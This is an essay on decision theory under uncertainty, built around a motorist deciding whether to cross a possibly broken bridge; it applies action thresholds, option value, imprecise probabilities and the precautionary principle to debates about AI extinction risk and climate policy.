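An inquiry can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to succeed. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can search for what he does not know, and Socrates answers in part that we will be better and braver if we believe we ought to inquire. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) treats this as an argument from expected value. He supposes, for amusement, that knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of looking for it, and concludes that inquiry is rational even if the chance that it can succeed is only one in a thousand.

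### Slowing down before turning back

If the fog is too thick for a torch, the motorist can still crawl across in first gear, ready to brake. Suppose this costs him 20 in time and strain and removes 60% of his expected loss. The threshold for crawling rather than driving normally is then 20/6,000, or about 0.33%. Turning back costs another 380 and removes the remaining 40%, so the threshold for turning back rather than crawling is 380/4,000, or 9.5%.

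| Total expected loss if the probability is | 1% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on normally | 100 | 324 | 550 | 1,000 |
| Crawl across | 60 | 150 | 240 | 420 |
| Turn back | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The two averages now lead to the same decision, because crawling is best at both 3.2% and 5.5%. The engineers still disagree, but it matters less which of them is right. If he crawls and the 10% estimate is right, his expected loss is only 20 more than if he had turned back. Without the option to crawl, his expected loss would have been 600 higher if he drove on rather than turning back and the higher estimate was right, or 300 higher if he turned back rather than driving on and the lower estimate was right.

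A middle course is valuable when it removes much of the danger while giving up little. If crawling removed only 5% of the expected loss, its threshold would be 4%, the same as for turning back, and he would have no reason to choose it at any probability.

### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Jeffrey points out that someone betting on whether lake ice is thick enough to skate on can adjust the stake to suit his confidence, but someone who steps onto the ice cannot limit how far he falls in if it breaks. The skater would only get wet, but when a mistake is permanent, people have more reason to wait for information before they commit themselves.

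Suppose a town is considering stocking its lake with a new species of fish. There is a 90% chance that the fish would be harmless and bring in 10 a year, and a 10% chance that they would ruin the lake and cost the town 30 a year. The town is planning for ten years, and after the first year a trial elsewhere will show whether the fish are harmless.

If the town could remove the fish later, it should introduce them now. It would expect to gain 6 in the first year (90% of 10 minus 10% of 30) and 81 over the next nine, because it would keep the fish only if they were harmless. The total is 87, compared with 81 if it waited for the trial.

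But fish that have bred in a lake are hard to remove. If they can't be removed, introducing them now has an expected gain of 90 minus 30, or 60, while waiting is still worth 81. The town should wait, even though the fish would probably do no harm and the expected gain from introducing them now is positive. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open "option value".

Waiting helps in this example only because of the trial. If the town would learn nothing during the year, waiting would only lose a year of expected gains, reducing the total from 60 to 54. Anyone who proposes delaying something dangerous therefore needs to explain what people will learn, or what protection they will build, in the meantime. Delay can also carry its own dangers.

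Driving off a broken bridge and losing his job are both irreversible for the motorist. If he can sleep in the car until dawn, at a loss of 60, and still keep the job, waiting postpones both. His expected loss from waiting is 64 if the chance that the bridge is broken is 1%, and 100 if it is 10%. At either probability, he would expect to lose more by driving on normally or turning back at once.

### "Big bang, low bar"

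Price wants "big bang, low bar" to become as familiar as "correlation is not causation". He uses it against a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Price objects that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger as confidently as the stakes require, though he does not try to show that AI will cause a disaster.

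The slogan follows from the threshold formula if the cost of precaution stays the same. If the loss is ten times larger, the threshold is a tenth of what it was. (Whether the threshold can keep shrinking towards zero as people claim ever larger losses is a harder question.) The slogan omits the cost of the precaution and how well it works. If the loss and the cost both double, the threshold stays the same.

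If a precaution against human extinction would harm society as much as a million deaths and would remove the whole danger, the threshold for taking it is about 0.0125%, given 8 billion people alive. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% and the median AI specialist's estimate of 3% are both far above that. If the precaution would remove only a hundredth of the danger, the threshold rises to 1.25%, even though the catastrophe is just as large, and the two groups should disagree about whether to take it.

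Price also argues that people who dismiss a catastrophic risk bear the burden of proof. They need an exceptionally strong case because wrongly ignoring such a risk would do so much harm, and he is sceptical of experts who dismiss one without allowing for the chance that they are wrong. Thiokol's managers reversed this burden before Challenger's last flight by looking for proof that the booster would fail.

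But the size of the burden depends on the proposal. Someone who advises the motorist to skip a precaution that costs 1 must show that the chance of danger is below 0.01%, while someone who advises him not to turn back need only show that it is below 4%. For a drastic enough measure, the burden falls on the person who proposes it, much as it falls on the prosecution in a criminal trial, which is Price's own example of an unequal burden of proof. His argument is strong against an editorial urging people to stop discussing the risk, since discussion takes little effort, but it would not show that any particular restriction on AI was worthwhile.

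*Nature* might reply that even discussion has a cost, because it takes attention from the harms AI does now. Price answers that people can work on both current harms and catastrophic risks, and that sensible regulation has to cover both. He also accepts that time and money are limited, so they disagree about the size of C.

Price suggests how low the bar should be by comparing AI with commercial aviation, which he estimates has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He regards this as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatened the species. The comparison is rough because the aviation figure is a risk per flight, repeated about 100,000 times a day, while the risk of extinction from AI is a total for a whole technology. The aviation figure also reflects what airlines have achieved, rather than a calculation that weighed the cost of further safety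 against the lives at stake.

Other industries accept very different risks. The largest single risk a well-run refinery routinely accepts is roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of one death, according to a former ExxonMobil risk assessor in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by MIRI, an institute that warns of extinction from AI. NASA's limit on the chance of killing the crew in a single mission is 1 in 270.

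These limits work differently from an action threshold. According to the engineer, companies look for the best ratio of benefit to cost when a risk is only financial, but try to bring risks to life below an acceptable level. For AI, the engineer starts from a 5% to 10% chance of extinction, the median in a 2023 survey of AI experts. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut this chance by a factor of 10 or 100, and that massive investment in safety research would cut it by another factor of 10. Starting from 5%, that would leave a chance between 0.005% and 0.05%. Even the lower figure is more than 16 times the limit of three in a million that Arthur Compton is said to have set before the first atomic bomb test.

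Premise 4 would apply to each of these reductions separately. The first tenfold cut, from 5% to 0.5%, removes 4.5 percentage points of risk, and the next removes only 0.45, so it is worth a tenth as much. Someone who believes in a fixed limit would insist on both. When the people in danger never agreed to the risk and others receive most of the benefit, one reason to prefer the fixed limit is that expected loss does not depend on who bears it. But if a limit is chosen without considering what must be given up, meeting it can require enormous sacrifices for a tiny gain in safety. The engineer acknowledges that the comparison leaves out the benefits of safe AI. Under premise 4, losing those benefits would count against a ban.

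### The argument from a 1% chance

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, Chappell treats a 1% chance of superintelligence within a decade as enough to justify urgent investigation and precautions. This threshold covers a whole class of responses, which can differ enormously in their burdens and effects. The critic who called the risk neither neglected nor tractable was using a common test for charitable projects, based on whether a problem is important, whether others neglect it, and whether more work would help.

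Tractability is r in the threshold formula. If there is a 0.5% chance of extinction and a research programme removes a thousandth of that risk, the programme averts 40,000 deaths in expectation. That could justify a great deal of research, but only if there is reason to believe the programme would reduce the risk by that much. The critic doubts there is, and also thinks the only way governments could regulate a technology that does not exist yet is to ban AI research altogether. Chappell did not try to answer him on tractability, so that part of the argument is unsupported.

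Neglect affects r less directly. If thousands of capable people already work on a problem, they have probably done the most useful things first, and the next researcher will remove less of the risk. This may be a good reason for a donor to give elsewhere, but it doesn't show that society should spend less than it does now. Another reader, who defended Chappell, gives his money to animal welfare and is unsure how much charities should spend on AI safety, but he thinks society as a whole should probably spend something on the risk.

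A third reader put the chance of human extinction over the next ten years at one in 10 million. That is an expected loss of 800 lives, and a programme that removed a thousandth of it would save less than one. He agreed that there should be some investigation and precaution but denied that more was urgent. At his figure he is right, but the figure leaves almost no room for error. If he gave just a 1 in 1,000 chance that the superforecasters' 0.38% was the better estimate, his own would rise to about four in a million, nearly 40 times higher. (Theirs covers a longer period, but most of the gap would remain if he allowed for that.)

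The first critic also compared the present with the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computing machine could do. Progress seemed rapid then too, but it took another century to build a general-purpose electronic computer. Chappell replied that saying something has a credible chance of happening is very different from saying it will happen. Lovelace could have been 99% confident that progress would soon stall and still have left a 1% chance that it would not.

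The critic answered that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that whoever makes them bears the burden of proof. This is the reverse of Price's rule, but the two are compatible, because the critic's rule is about the evidence needed to believe an improbable claim and Price's is about the evidence needed to ignore a danger. A person may have too little evidence to do either. The critic's rule still partly supports an objection to Chappell, because if the prior was one in a million, reaching even 1% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000.

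### Whether scientists should take the stakes into account

So far the stakes have affected only what the motorist should do. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that they also affect which hypotheses scientists should accept. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work, but no hypothesis is ever completely proven, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought this decision should depend on how serious a mistake would be. We should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

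Jeffrey accepted that a decision to act depends on values, but concluded that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The evidence of its safety might be good enough for a vet vaccinating a pet monkey but not for a doctor vaccinating a child. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Applying the doctor's stricter standard to everyone would make the vet reject a vaccine that was good enough for the monkey.

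The engineers did what Jeffrey recommends by giving the motorist probabilities. If the engineer who said 1% had said only that the bridge was standing, the motorist might not have bothered to look. If the other engineer had said only that it was unsafe, the motorist might have turned back even though crawling across would have been nearly as good.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and so has still had to decide that the evidence was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he admitted that Rudner's objection was one of the weightiest against his view. In practice the engineer has to stop investigating at some point, and when he should stop depends on how the motorist will use the figure. If the motorist's threshold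 for acting is 4%, it is worth working out whether the chance is 3% or 5%, but if the threshold is 0.01%, a rough guess is good enough because both figures are far above it.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that Rudner's conclusion holds for scientists who advise governments, partly because they often have to report their results in a prescribed form. For instance, an engineer who estimates a probability of between 0.5% and 2% might have to tick a box marked "negligible" or one marked "low". To choose, he has to decide whether it would be worse to understate the risk or to overstate it.

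In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas finds such decisions much earlier in scientific work. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Someone who classifies doubtful slides as cancerous risks making dioxin look more dangerous than it is, which could lead to needless regulation. Classifying them as healthy risks making it look too safe, which could lead to too little regulation, and one industry-sponsored re-examination did help to weaken water standards in Maine.

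The politicians who read the final report cannot make this judgement, because they cannot interpret the slides. Douglas therefore thinks that scientists should consider the foreseeable consequences of errors when the evidence is uncertain. She does not think that values can replace evidence, and she wants scientists to discuss these choices openly.

That openness matters because the decision-maker may otherwise count the stakes twice. Suppose an engineer's honest estimate is 2%, but he tells the motorist 10% because a death would be terrible. The motorist has already allowed for his death by setting the loss at 10,000. If his only options are to drive on or turn back, he will turn back, losing 400 to avoid an expected loss of 200. An engineer who has raised his estimate out of caution should say so and by how much, so the motorist can correct for it. If the evidence supports anything from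 1% to 10%, the motorist needs to hear the range.

### Whether knowledge requires more when the stakes are high

Some philosophers go further than Rudner and hold that the stakes affect what a person knows. They usually compare two people with the same evidence. In a version by Friedman (2026), Lois wants to deposit a cheque on a Friday but finds a long queue at the bank. She remembers that it was open on a Saturday a few weeks ago, and decides to come back the next day. It won't matter much if she is wrong, and most people would say she knows the bank will be open. The second person in such pairs, here called Hiram, has the same evidence but will suffer badly if the bank is closed. Many people feel that he should make sure, and that he doesn't know it will be open.

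The same thing can happen with testimony. Suppose two people hear from equally reliable strangers that a pharmacy stays open until ten. One wants toothpaste, so he can take the stranger's word. The other needs insulin tonight, so she should phone ahead before she drives past the last pharmacy she can see is open.

Some philosophers argue from such cases that if you know something, you can rely on it when you decide what to do. The woman who needs insulin can't rely on what the stranger told her, so on this view she doesn't know that the pharmacy is open, even though the man who wants toothpaste may know it on the same evidence. Critics find it strange that someone could lose knowledge because she needs insulin, which has no bearing on the pharmacy's opening hours.

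Weatherson (2024) argues in *Knowledge* that the odds matter, not the size of the stakes. The odds compare what a person stands to lose by being wrong with what he gains by not checking. A person can therefore lose knowledge even when little is at stake, if not checking would save even less. This fits the action threshold, which also depends on a ratio. On this view, the woman cannot simply take the pharmacy's hours for granted, because she can confirm them with a short phone call.

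There is another explanation for why she should phone. McGrath, in *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, examines the idea that people in her position still know, but something about their situation prevents them from using what they know as a reason to act. She would then know that the pharmacy is open and still be right to phone.

The dispute makes little difference to the motorist, who would hardly claim to know that the bridge is standing when there is a 1% or 10% chance that it is not. It matters more to the woman who designed the bridge, who might say that she knows it is sound and conclude that the warning is false and needs no investigation. Neither Weatherson's view nor the one that McGrath examines supports that conclusion. If the chance that she is wrong is more than about 0.01%, and checking has a cost of 1, she should check before she drives across, whether we describe her as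 lacking knowledge or as having knowledge that she cannot rely on.

A person can therefore say "I don't believe it, but I will check" without contradiction. The motorist thinks the bridge is probably standing, but he also thinks the chance of a gap is large enough to justify a short walk. He does not have to pretend to be more worried than he is. His decision to look also gives no one else a reason to think the bridge is down, since he would have looked even if the chance were only one in a thousand.

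He should sometimes do more than check, even if he doesn't believe the warning. If the chance that the bridge is out is 10% and he can neither look nor crawl across, he should turn back and give up 400, although he still thinks the bridge is nine times as likely to be standing as not. A check is useful only if it comes in time and he is prepared to act on the result. For example, a report due next month won't protect people living below a dam that may burst tonight.

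## Deciding when no probability can be trusted

Comparing a probability with his action threshold helps the motorist only if he can trust the probability. Suppose both engineers admit they were guessing, because neither has records of bridges like this one. The motorist has nothing to calculate with if he ignores their figures, but using them may lead him to give the numbers more weight than the evidence supports.

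### The case against the estimates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this objection to forecasts of human extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past frequencies, a theory or his own judgement, but that none of the three works for extinction.

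Past frequencies are calculated from a reference class, a set of earlier cases that resemble the one at hand. An insurer can use the accident records of drivers in one city, and different records might change its estimate by 20%. For human extinction from AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

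A good theory can make up for missing records. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can use physics to work out how often much larger ones should happen and how large one would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. With AI, the unknowns are technical progress and how people govern it, and nobody knows how to model either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing AGI would need by assuming it would need about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor think this assumption is far weaker than those in the asteroid calculation. It also has no bearing on whether people could control AGI.

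The remaining way to estimate the probability is by judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a high estimate among the AI specialists was at least 100 times a low one among the superforecasters, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that the forecasters' written reasons were speculation anyone might offer. They also don't think a good record on other questions is enough, since we would not believe an accurate election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year.

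They also argue that a good record can fail to reveal that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster gives the wrong probability for only about one event in a hundred, and is never off by more than one percentage point. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

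That result depends on the even spread. If both forecast only events with a one in a million chance, the second forecaster would expect about ten in every thousand to happen and would almost certainly see none, so a thousand questions would be enough to show his error. But the rare events we can check in such numbers are things like equipment failures, and a sceptic could fairly ask whether skill at predicting those carries over to AI.

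Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring rules also push estimates up, because an unsure forecaster scores best on average by reporting the mean of the probabilities they consider possible, which can be well above the median. But the mean is the right figure for comparing expected losses.

Their most persuasive argument is that a government should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They have no objection to private people or companies using the estimates. The motorist may turn back on a hunch, since he bears the consequences. But an official who closes the bridge owes everyone who needs to cross it a better explanation than an engineer's guess of 10%.

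They therefore advise governments not to restrict AI development because of these estimates. They recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence, and they find forecasts of nearer, better-defined events, such as AI's effects on jobs, more useful.

### Whether "we cannot know" means "it will be fine"

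AI as Normal Technology asserts that restrictions are likely to increase the risk. Several readers replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident of this, or even that restrictions are unnecessary. One agreed that a policy should do some good if the risk is negligible, but thought it should also do some good if the risk is high. Another pointed out that restrictions might have enormous costs, which nobody had counted.

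Another reader raised a problem for both sides. Forecasts of extinction from AI take into account the precautions the forecaster expects, so they do not show how likely extinction would be without those precautions or how much a further one would help. Similarly, if astronomers expected people to deflect any dangerous asteroid, they would put the chance of an impact near zero, even though people would still need to deflect it.

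The blogger Scott Alexander calls it the "safe uncertainty fallacy" to argue that we have no idea what will happen and therefore it will be fine. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of making this argument. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, that extinction from AI was one distant possibility among many, and that we should "take the plunge".

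Alexander looks for a stronger version of Cowen's argument. One version is that no major invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the base rate is about zero. He replies that a more intelligent species has succeeded one of our ancestors about a dozen times and wiped out its predecessor each time, which gives a base rate of about 100%. Another version is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. Alexander responds by imagining a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Its crew might be scientists, missionaries or traders, but thinking of more harmless reasons for the visit does not make us safer.

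His own rule is that someone who is totally uncertain about a claim should give it a probability of 50%. This has a similar weakness, because total ignorance doesn't support 50% any more than it supports 0%. A motorist who knew nothing about a bridge could not give 50% each to "only the first span has fallen", "only the second span has fallen" and "every span is standing", because at most one of these can be true and the probabilities would add up to 150%. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the related objection that treating unknown probabilities as equal is arbitrary, since by hypothesis we have no reason to think they are equal.

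Narayanan and Kapoor have a better answer than Cowen's. They accept that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they argue that the burden of evidence falls on those who use high estimates to justify restricting others' freedom. This argument does not assume that AI is safe, so it avoids the fallacy Alexander describes.

The objection to imposing something on others because of a belief that reasonable people reject is strongest against coercive measures. It gives little reason to refuse research, which restricts nobody. It is also weaker when the activity being restricted endangers people who never agreed to it. If a company sent driverless lorries over a bridge that might collapse onto a crowded beach, the swimmers could make the same objection, since the company would be putting them at risk because of a belief that reasonable people reject, namely that the bridge is safe.

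### Using a range instead of a single figure

Someone who cannot justify a single probability may still justify a range. Philosophers call such a range or set of probabilities an imprecise probability. If the engineers' figures are the ends of the range, the motorist can say that the bridge is probably standing and that the chance of a gap is at least 1%, but not whether that chance is above 4%, his threshold for turning back at a cost of 400.

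Hill (2018) explains in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* why someone might keep a range of probabilities rather than average it. Imagine two urns containing black and white balls. You have drawn a ball from one urn a million times, putting it back each time, and half the draws were black. You know nothing about the mixture in the other. If you had to give a single probability of drawing black, you might say 50% for both, and then you should be equally happy to bet on either. Many people would rather bet on the urn they have tested, and Hill thinks this can be reasonable. A range can express the difference, for example 50% for the tested urn and 25% to 75% for the other.

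The motorist then needs a rule for choosing when he has only a range of probabilities. The most modest rule is to prefer an option only if it does better at every probability in the range. By this rule, he should look with a torch on a clear night, because looking has an expected cost of at most 41 and driving on has an expected loss of at least 100. In thick fog, he must either drive on or turn back at a cost of 400. The rule doesn't settle that choice, because driving on is better at 1% and turning back is better at 10%.

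The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that always gives an answer. For each option, the driver finds the largest expected loss across the range of probabilities, then chooses the option for which that loss is smallest. It is 1,000 for driving on and 400 for turning back, so he turns back. An older rule, maximin, compares the worst outcomes without using probabilities. Under maximin, he would turn back even if that meant losing 9,000, however small the chance of a gap.

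He can also give some weight to the best expected result. With equal weights on the best and worst results, driving on counts as 550 and he turns back. With a quarter of the weight on the worst result, it counts as 325 and he drives on. Or he can minimise his largest possible regret, where regret is how much worse his choice turns out than the best one available. At 10%, driving on is 600 worse than turning back, and at 1%, turning back is 300 worse than driving on, so he turns back.

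| Rule | Clear night: look or drive on? | Fog: turn back for 400 or drive on? | Turn back if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better at every probability | Look | No answer | 100 |
| Best worst expected result | Look | Turn back | 1,000 |
| Three quarters of the weight on the best, one quarter on the worst | Look | Drive on | 325 |
| Equal weight on best and worst | Look | Turn back | 550 |
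| Smallest possible regret | Look | Turn back | 550 |

The rules all lead to the same choice about the torch, but to different choices about turning back, because they build in different amounts of caution. No fact about the bridge could show which amount is right. In the fog, putting a third of the weight on the worst result is the same as treating the probability as 4%. Someone who rejected any single probability as unjustified would then have to justify that weight.

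Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule depends only on the highest probability in the range. If the motorist phones a third engineer who says 50%, and extends his range to include it, he should give up anything less than 5,000 to avoid crossing, even if the other two engineers consider the third incompetent. For a hazard with hundreds of published estimates, the most alarmed person anyone would count as an expert would determine the decision. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the general policy of eliminating the worst case "a terrible idea" for regulators, though he finds it attractive in some special conditions.

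It can also lead people to reverse their own plans. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) studies a version in which a government follows its experts when they all agree and otherwise picks the policy whose worst expected result is best. In the paper's example, experts know there is a one in three chance that the climate is only slightly sensitive to carbon dioxide, but not how the remaining two-thirds chance is split between medium and high sensitivity.

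Suppose plan A works if sensitivity is low or high, and plan B works if it is medium or high. Plan B has a two in three chance of working and plan A might have only one in three, so the government chooses B. If it then learns that sensitivity is not high, A still has at least a one in three chance, but B's chance might be close to zero, so the government switches to A. If it learns instead that sensitivity is high, both plans work. It could have known from the start that neither finding would make it prefer B. Bastianello and colleagues propose adding specific probabilities to the range before deciding, which removes the reversal but can make the rule even more cautious.

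### Demanding more confidence when the stakes are higher

Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, set out a rule in which the range of probabilities used depends on the stakes. The larger the stakes, the more confidence a person needs in a probability judgement before relying on it. The motorist might have a best guess of 3%, be fairly confident of 1% to 10%, and be very confident of 0.1% to 30%. He uses the best guess for small decisions and the wider ranges for serious ones.

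Suppose he could send his luggage ahead in a driverless cart. He would lose 100 if the bridge was down, and keeping the luggage back would cost 4. The ratio of cost to loss is 4%, the same as when he drives across himself and turning back costs 400. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, with a fixed range of 1% to 10%, he keeps the luggage back because the worst expected loss from sending it is 10, which is more than 4. Under Hill's approach, he can use his best guess for such a small matter. The expected loss from sending the luggage is then 3, which is less than 4, so he sends it. For his own crossing, he uses a range at least as wide as 1% to 10%, and he turns back if he judges each option by its worst expected result.

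Scientists sometimes report ranges in a form that suits this rule. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, takes as an example an official assessment of how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Its best estimate is 3°C. It gives 2.5 to 4°C as the likely range, with high confidence, and a figure below 5°C as very likely, with medium confidence. An engineer might plan for 3°C when designing a cheap drain, but should also consider what happens at 5°C when designing a city's sea wall.

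A critic could object that this counts the stakes twice, since a large loss already raises the expected loss. Hill would reply that the motorist has not changed his estimate and has only declined to rely on a judgement he is unsure of when his life depends on it. But somebody has to decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires, and Hill treats that decision as reflecting a person's attitudes, not the evidence. Two motorists with the same information could therefore choose differently without either being mistaken.

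### The precautionary principle and the dangers of precaution

Governments that lack reliable probabilities often appeal to the precautionary principle, which in everyday terms means "better safe than sorry". *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) distinguishes weak forms from strong ones. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak form, under which governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

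Sunstein considers it a truism that lack of proof is not a good reason to ignore a possible danger, but people have ignored dangers for that reason. Thiokol's managers approved Challenger's last launch because nobody could prove that the booster would fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, where regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease until it was too late to prevent much of the harm.

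Sunstein attacks the strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires a government to regulate any possible danger to people or the environment, however weak the evidence and however high the cost. He objects that this forbids every course of action, because precautions create risks too. The motorist could not cross the bridge, because it may be down, but he also could not turn back, because he may crash in the fog, or wait by the roadside, where a lorry may hit him.

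Sunstein gives many real examples. Strict testing protects patients from dangerous drugs but delays drugs that would have saved lives. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Tighter limits on arsenic in American drinking water might save from five to more than a hundred lives a year, but the expense could lead some people to leave the public supply and dig private wells, where arsenic levels can be higher. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one risk and overlook the others.

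Even the cautious choice can be unclear. The encyclopedia describes a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying. A chemical might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. The harm to the animals counts as a loss of 5, and the death of the lake as a loss of 12. The lake might also recover by itself, or die whatever anyone does. The worst possible loss is 17 with the chemical and 12 without it, so doing nothing is the maximin choice. But doing nothing could mean losing a lake that the chemical would have saved, a regret of 7, while the regret from adding it is at most 5. Adding the chemical is therefore the better choice under the regret rule. Hansson thinks doing nothing is the precautionary choice, while others favour the regret rule.

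Defenders reply that Sunstein attacks a version of the principle that almost nobody holds. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel requires that a version of the principle not forbid the precaution it recommends, and that people choose the least burdensome precaution that passes this test. Suppose the motorist avoids any course with a credible chance of death of at least 1%. He must not drive straight across, but he may turn back, because the chance of a crash on the way home is far below 1%. If he can look first, he should do that instead.

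This answers the objection that precaution leads to paralysis, but it requires at least a rough comparison of probabilities. When a precaution might itself cause a catastrophe, and nobody can say which danger is more likely, Steel's test may rule out both taking the precaution and forgoing it, or it may rule out neither.

### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers a narrower principle, which recommends avoiding the worst case only under certain conditions. Gardiner (2004) takes three of them from John Rawls's theory of justice. The people deciding must lack reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and face outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner later added that the threat must be realistic.

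As Sunstein (2024) reports, Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two gambles. In the first you will either receive $100 or be shot, and in the second you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, you should take the second gamble, because the extra $50 matters little and being shot matters a great deal.

Gardiner thinks climate change meets the conditions. The worst outcomes are catastrophic, and nobody knows the probability of abrupt changes. One estimate put the cost of stabilising emissions at about 2% of world production. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that a permanent loss of 2% would delay the doubling of Americans' income from 2060 to 2062.

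The motorist meets the conditions for looking with a torch, but probably not for turning back, because he cares about the job he would lose. The condition that we care little about the gains is also a problem for proposals to stop AI development, because someone who expects AI to cure major diseases will not agree that it holds. Sunstein also warns against eliminating possible "miracles" along with the worst case.

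Another philosopher, Greg Bognar, objects that the principle is unnecessary because, in the cases it covers, people would reach the same decision by treating the outcomes as equally likely and maximising expected value. This is true of Gardiner's gambles, where an even chance of being shot is plainly not worth $50. Defenders answer that assuming equal probabilities gives a false impression of control. But Bognar's point suggests that the principle's conditions largely determine the decision. When the gain is trivial and the possible loss terrible, a wide range of probabilities leads to the same choice, so it hardly matters which rule one uses.

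If the chance of being shot were one in ten million, however, you might sensibly take the first gamble. Much therefore depends on which threats count as realistic. Hopster notes that scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that precaution is warranted only against a realistic possibility of harm. Someone who says that nobody can estimate the danger at all must still decide whether it is realistic, which is a rough judgement of probability.

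### Policies that do well across the whole range

When the uncertainty has limits, Sunstein suggests looking for a policy whose benefits exceed its costs at both ends of the range. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, a government should adopt it without waiting to learn where in the range they fall. The same reasoning can also count against restrictions. If a technology does $500 million of harm and its benefits are between $600 million and $500 billion, banning it would be a mistake.

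Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar, but their test is stricter because a policy must do some good even if the risk is negligible. Following this literally, the motorist would leave his torch in the car, since the walk is wasted effort if the bridge is certainly standing. Some policies pass the test because they also serve another purpose. Gardiner points to energy savings that would pay for themselves even if the climate did not warm. A requirement to report serious AI accidents would also be useful even if AI could never cause extinction.

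For other precautions, a more reasonable test is that they never turn out much worse than the alternatives. Even if the motorist's range runs from 0% to 10%, looking with a torch can waste at most 1, while driving on without looking could leave him 959 worse off in expectation. He should therefore look if he has some reason to think that the upper part of the range is realistic, even without a probability he can trust.

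The same test favours crawling across in the fog, which has an expected loss of 60 at 1% and 420 at 10%. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule he would turn back, because the 400 he loses by turning back is less than 420. That would save him 20 if the higher estimate is right, but leave him 340 worse off if the lower one is. If he can't crawl either, no option does well across the whole range, and he has to decide how cautious to be.

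## Very small probabilities and very large claimed losses

Premise 1 requires a probability too large to treat as zero, and the action threshold seems to determine how large. If the accident counts as a loss of 10,000 and the detour as a loss of 5, the motorist can ignore any chance below 0.05%, but the threshold falls as the loss from the accident grows. Suppose the man at the petrol station adds that a coach carrying 99 people will follow the motorist onto the bridge. If each life counts for 10,000, the threshold drops to 5 in a million. If the man says the accident will start a war that kills a billion people, it drops to one in two trillion. The motorist thinks this is nonsense, but he may hesitate to say the chance is lower than that. If the claimed loss can grow without limit, the threshold falls towards zero, and it seems that anyone can make him do anything by naming a large enough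 disaster.

### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that we should wager on God's existence, because a chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything we give up for it. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, posed a similar problem without infinite rewards. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless we give him five dollars. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

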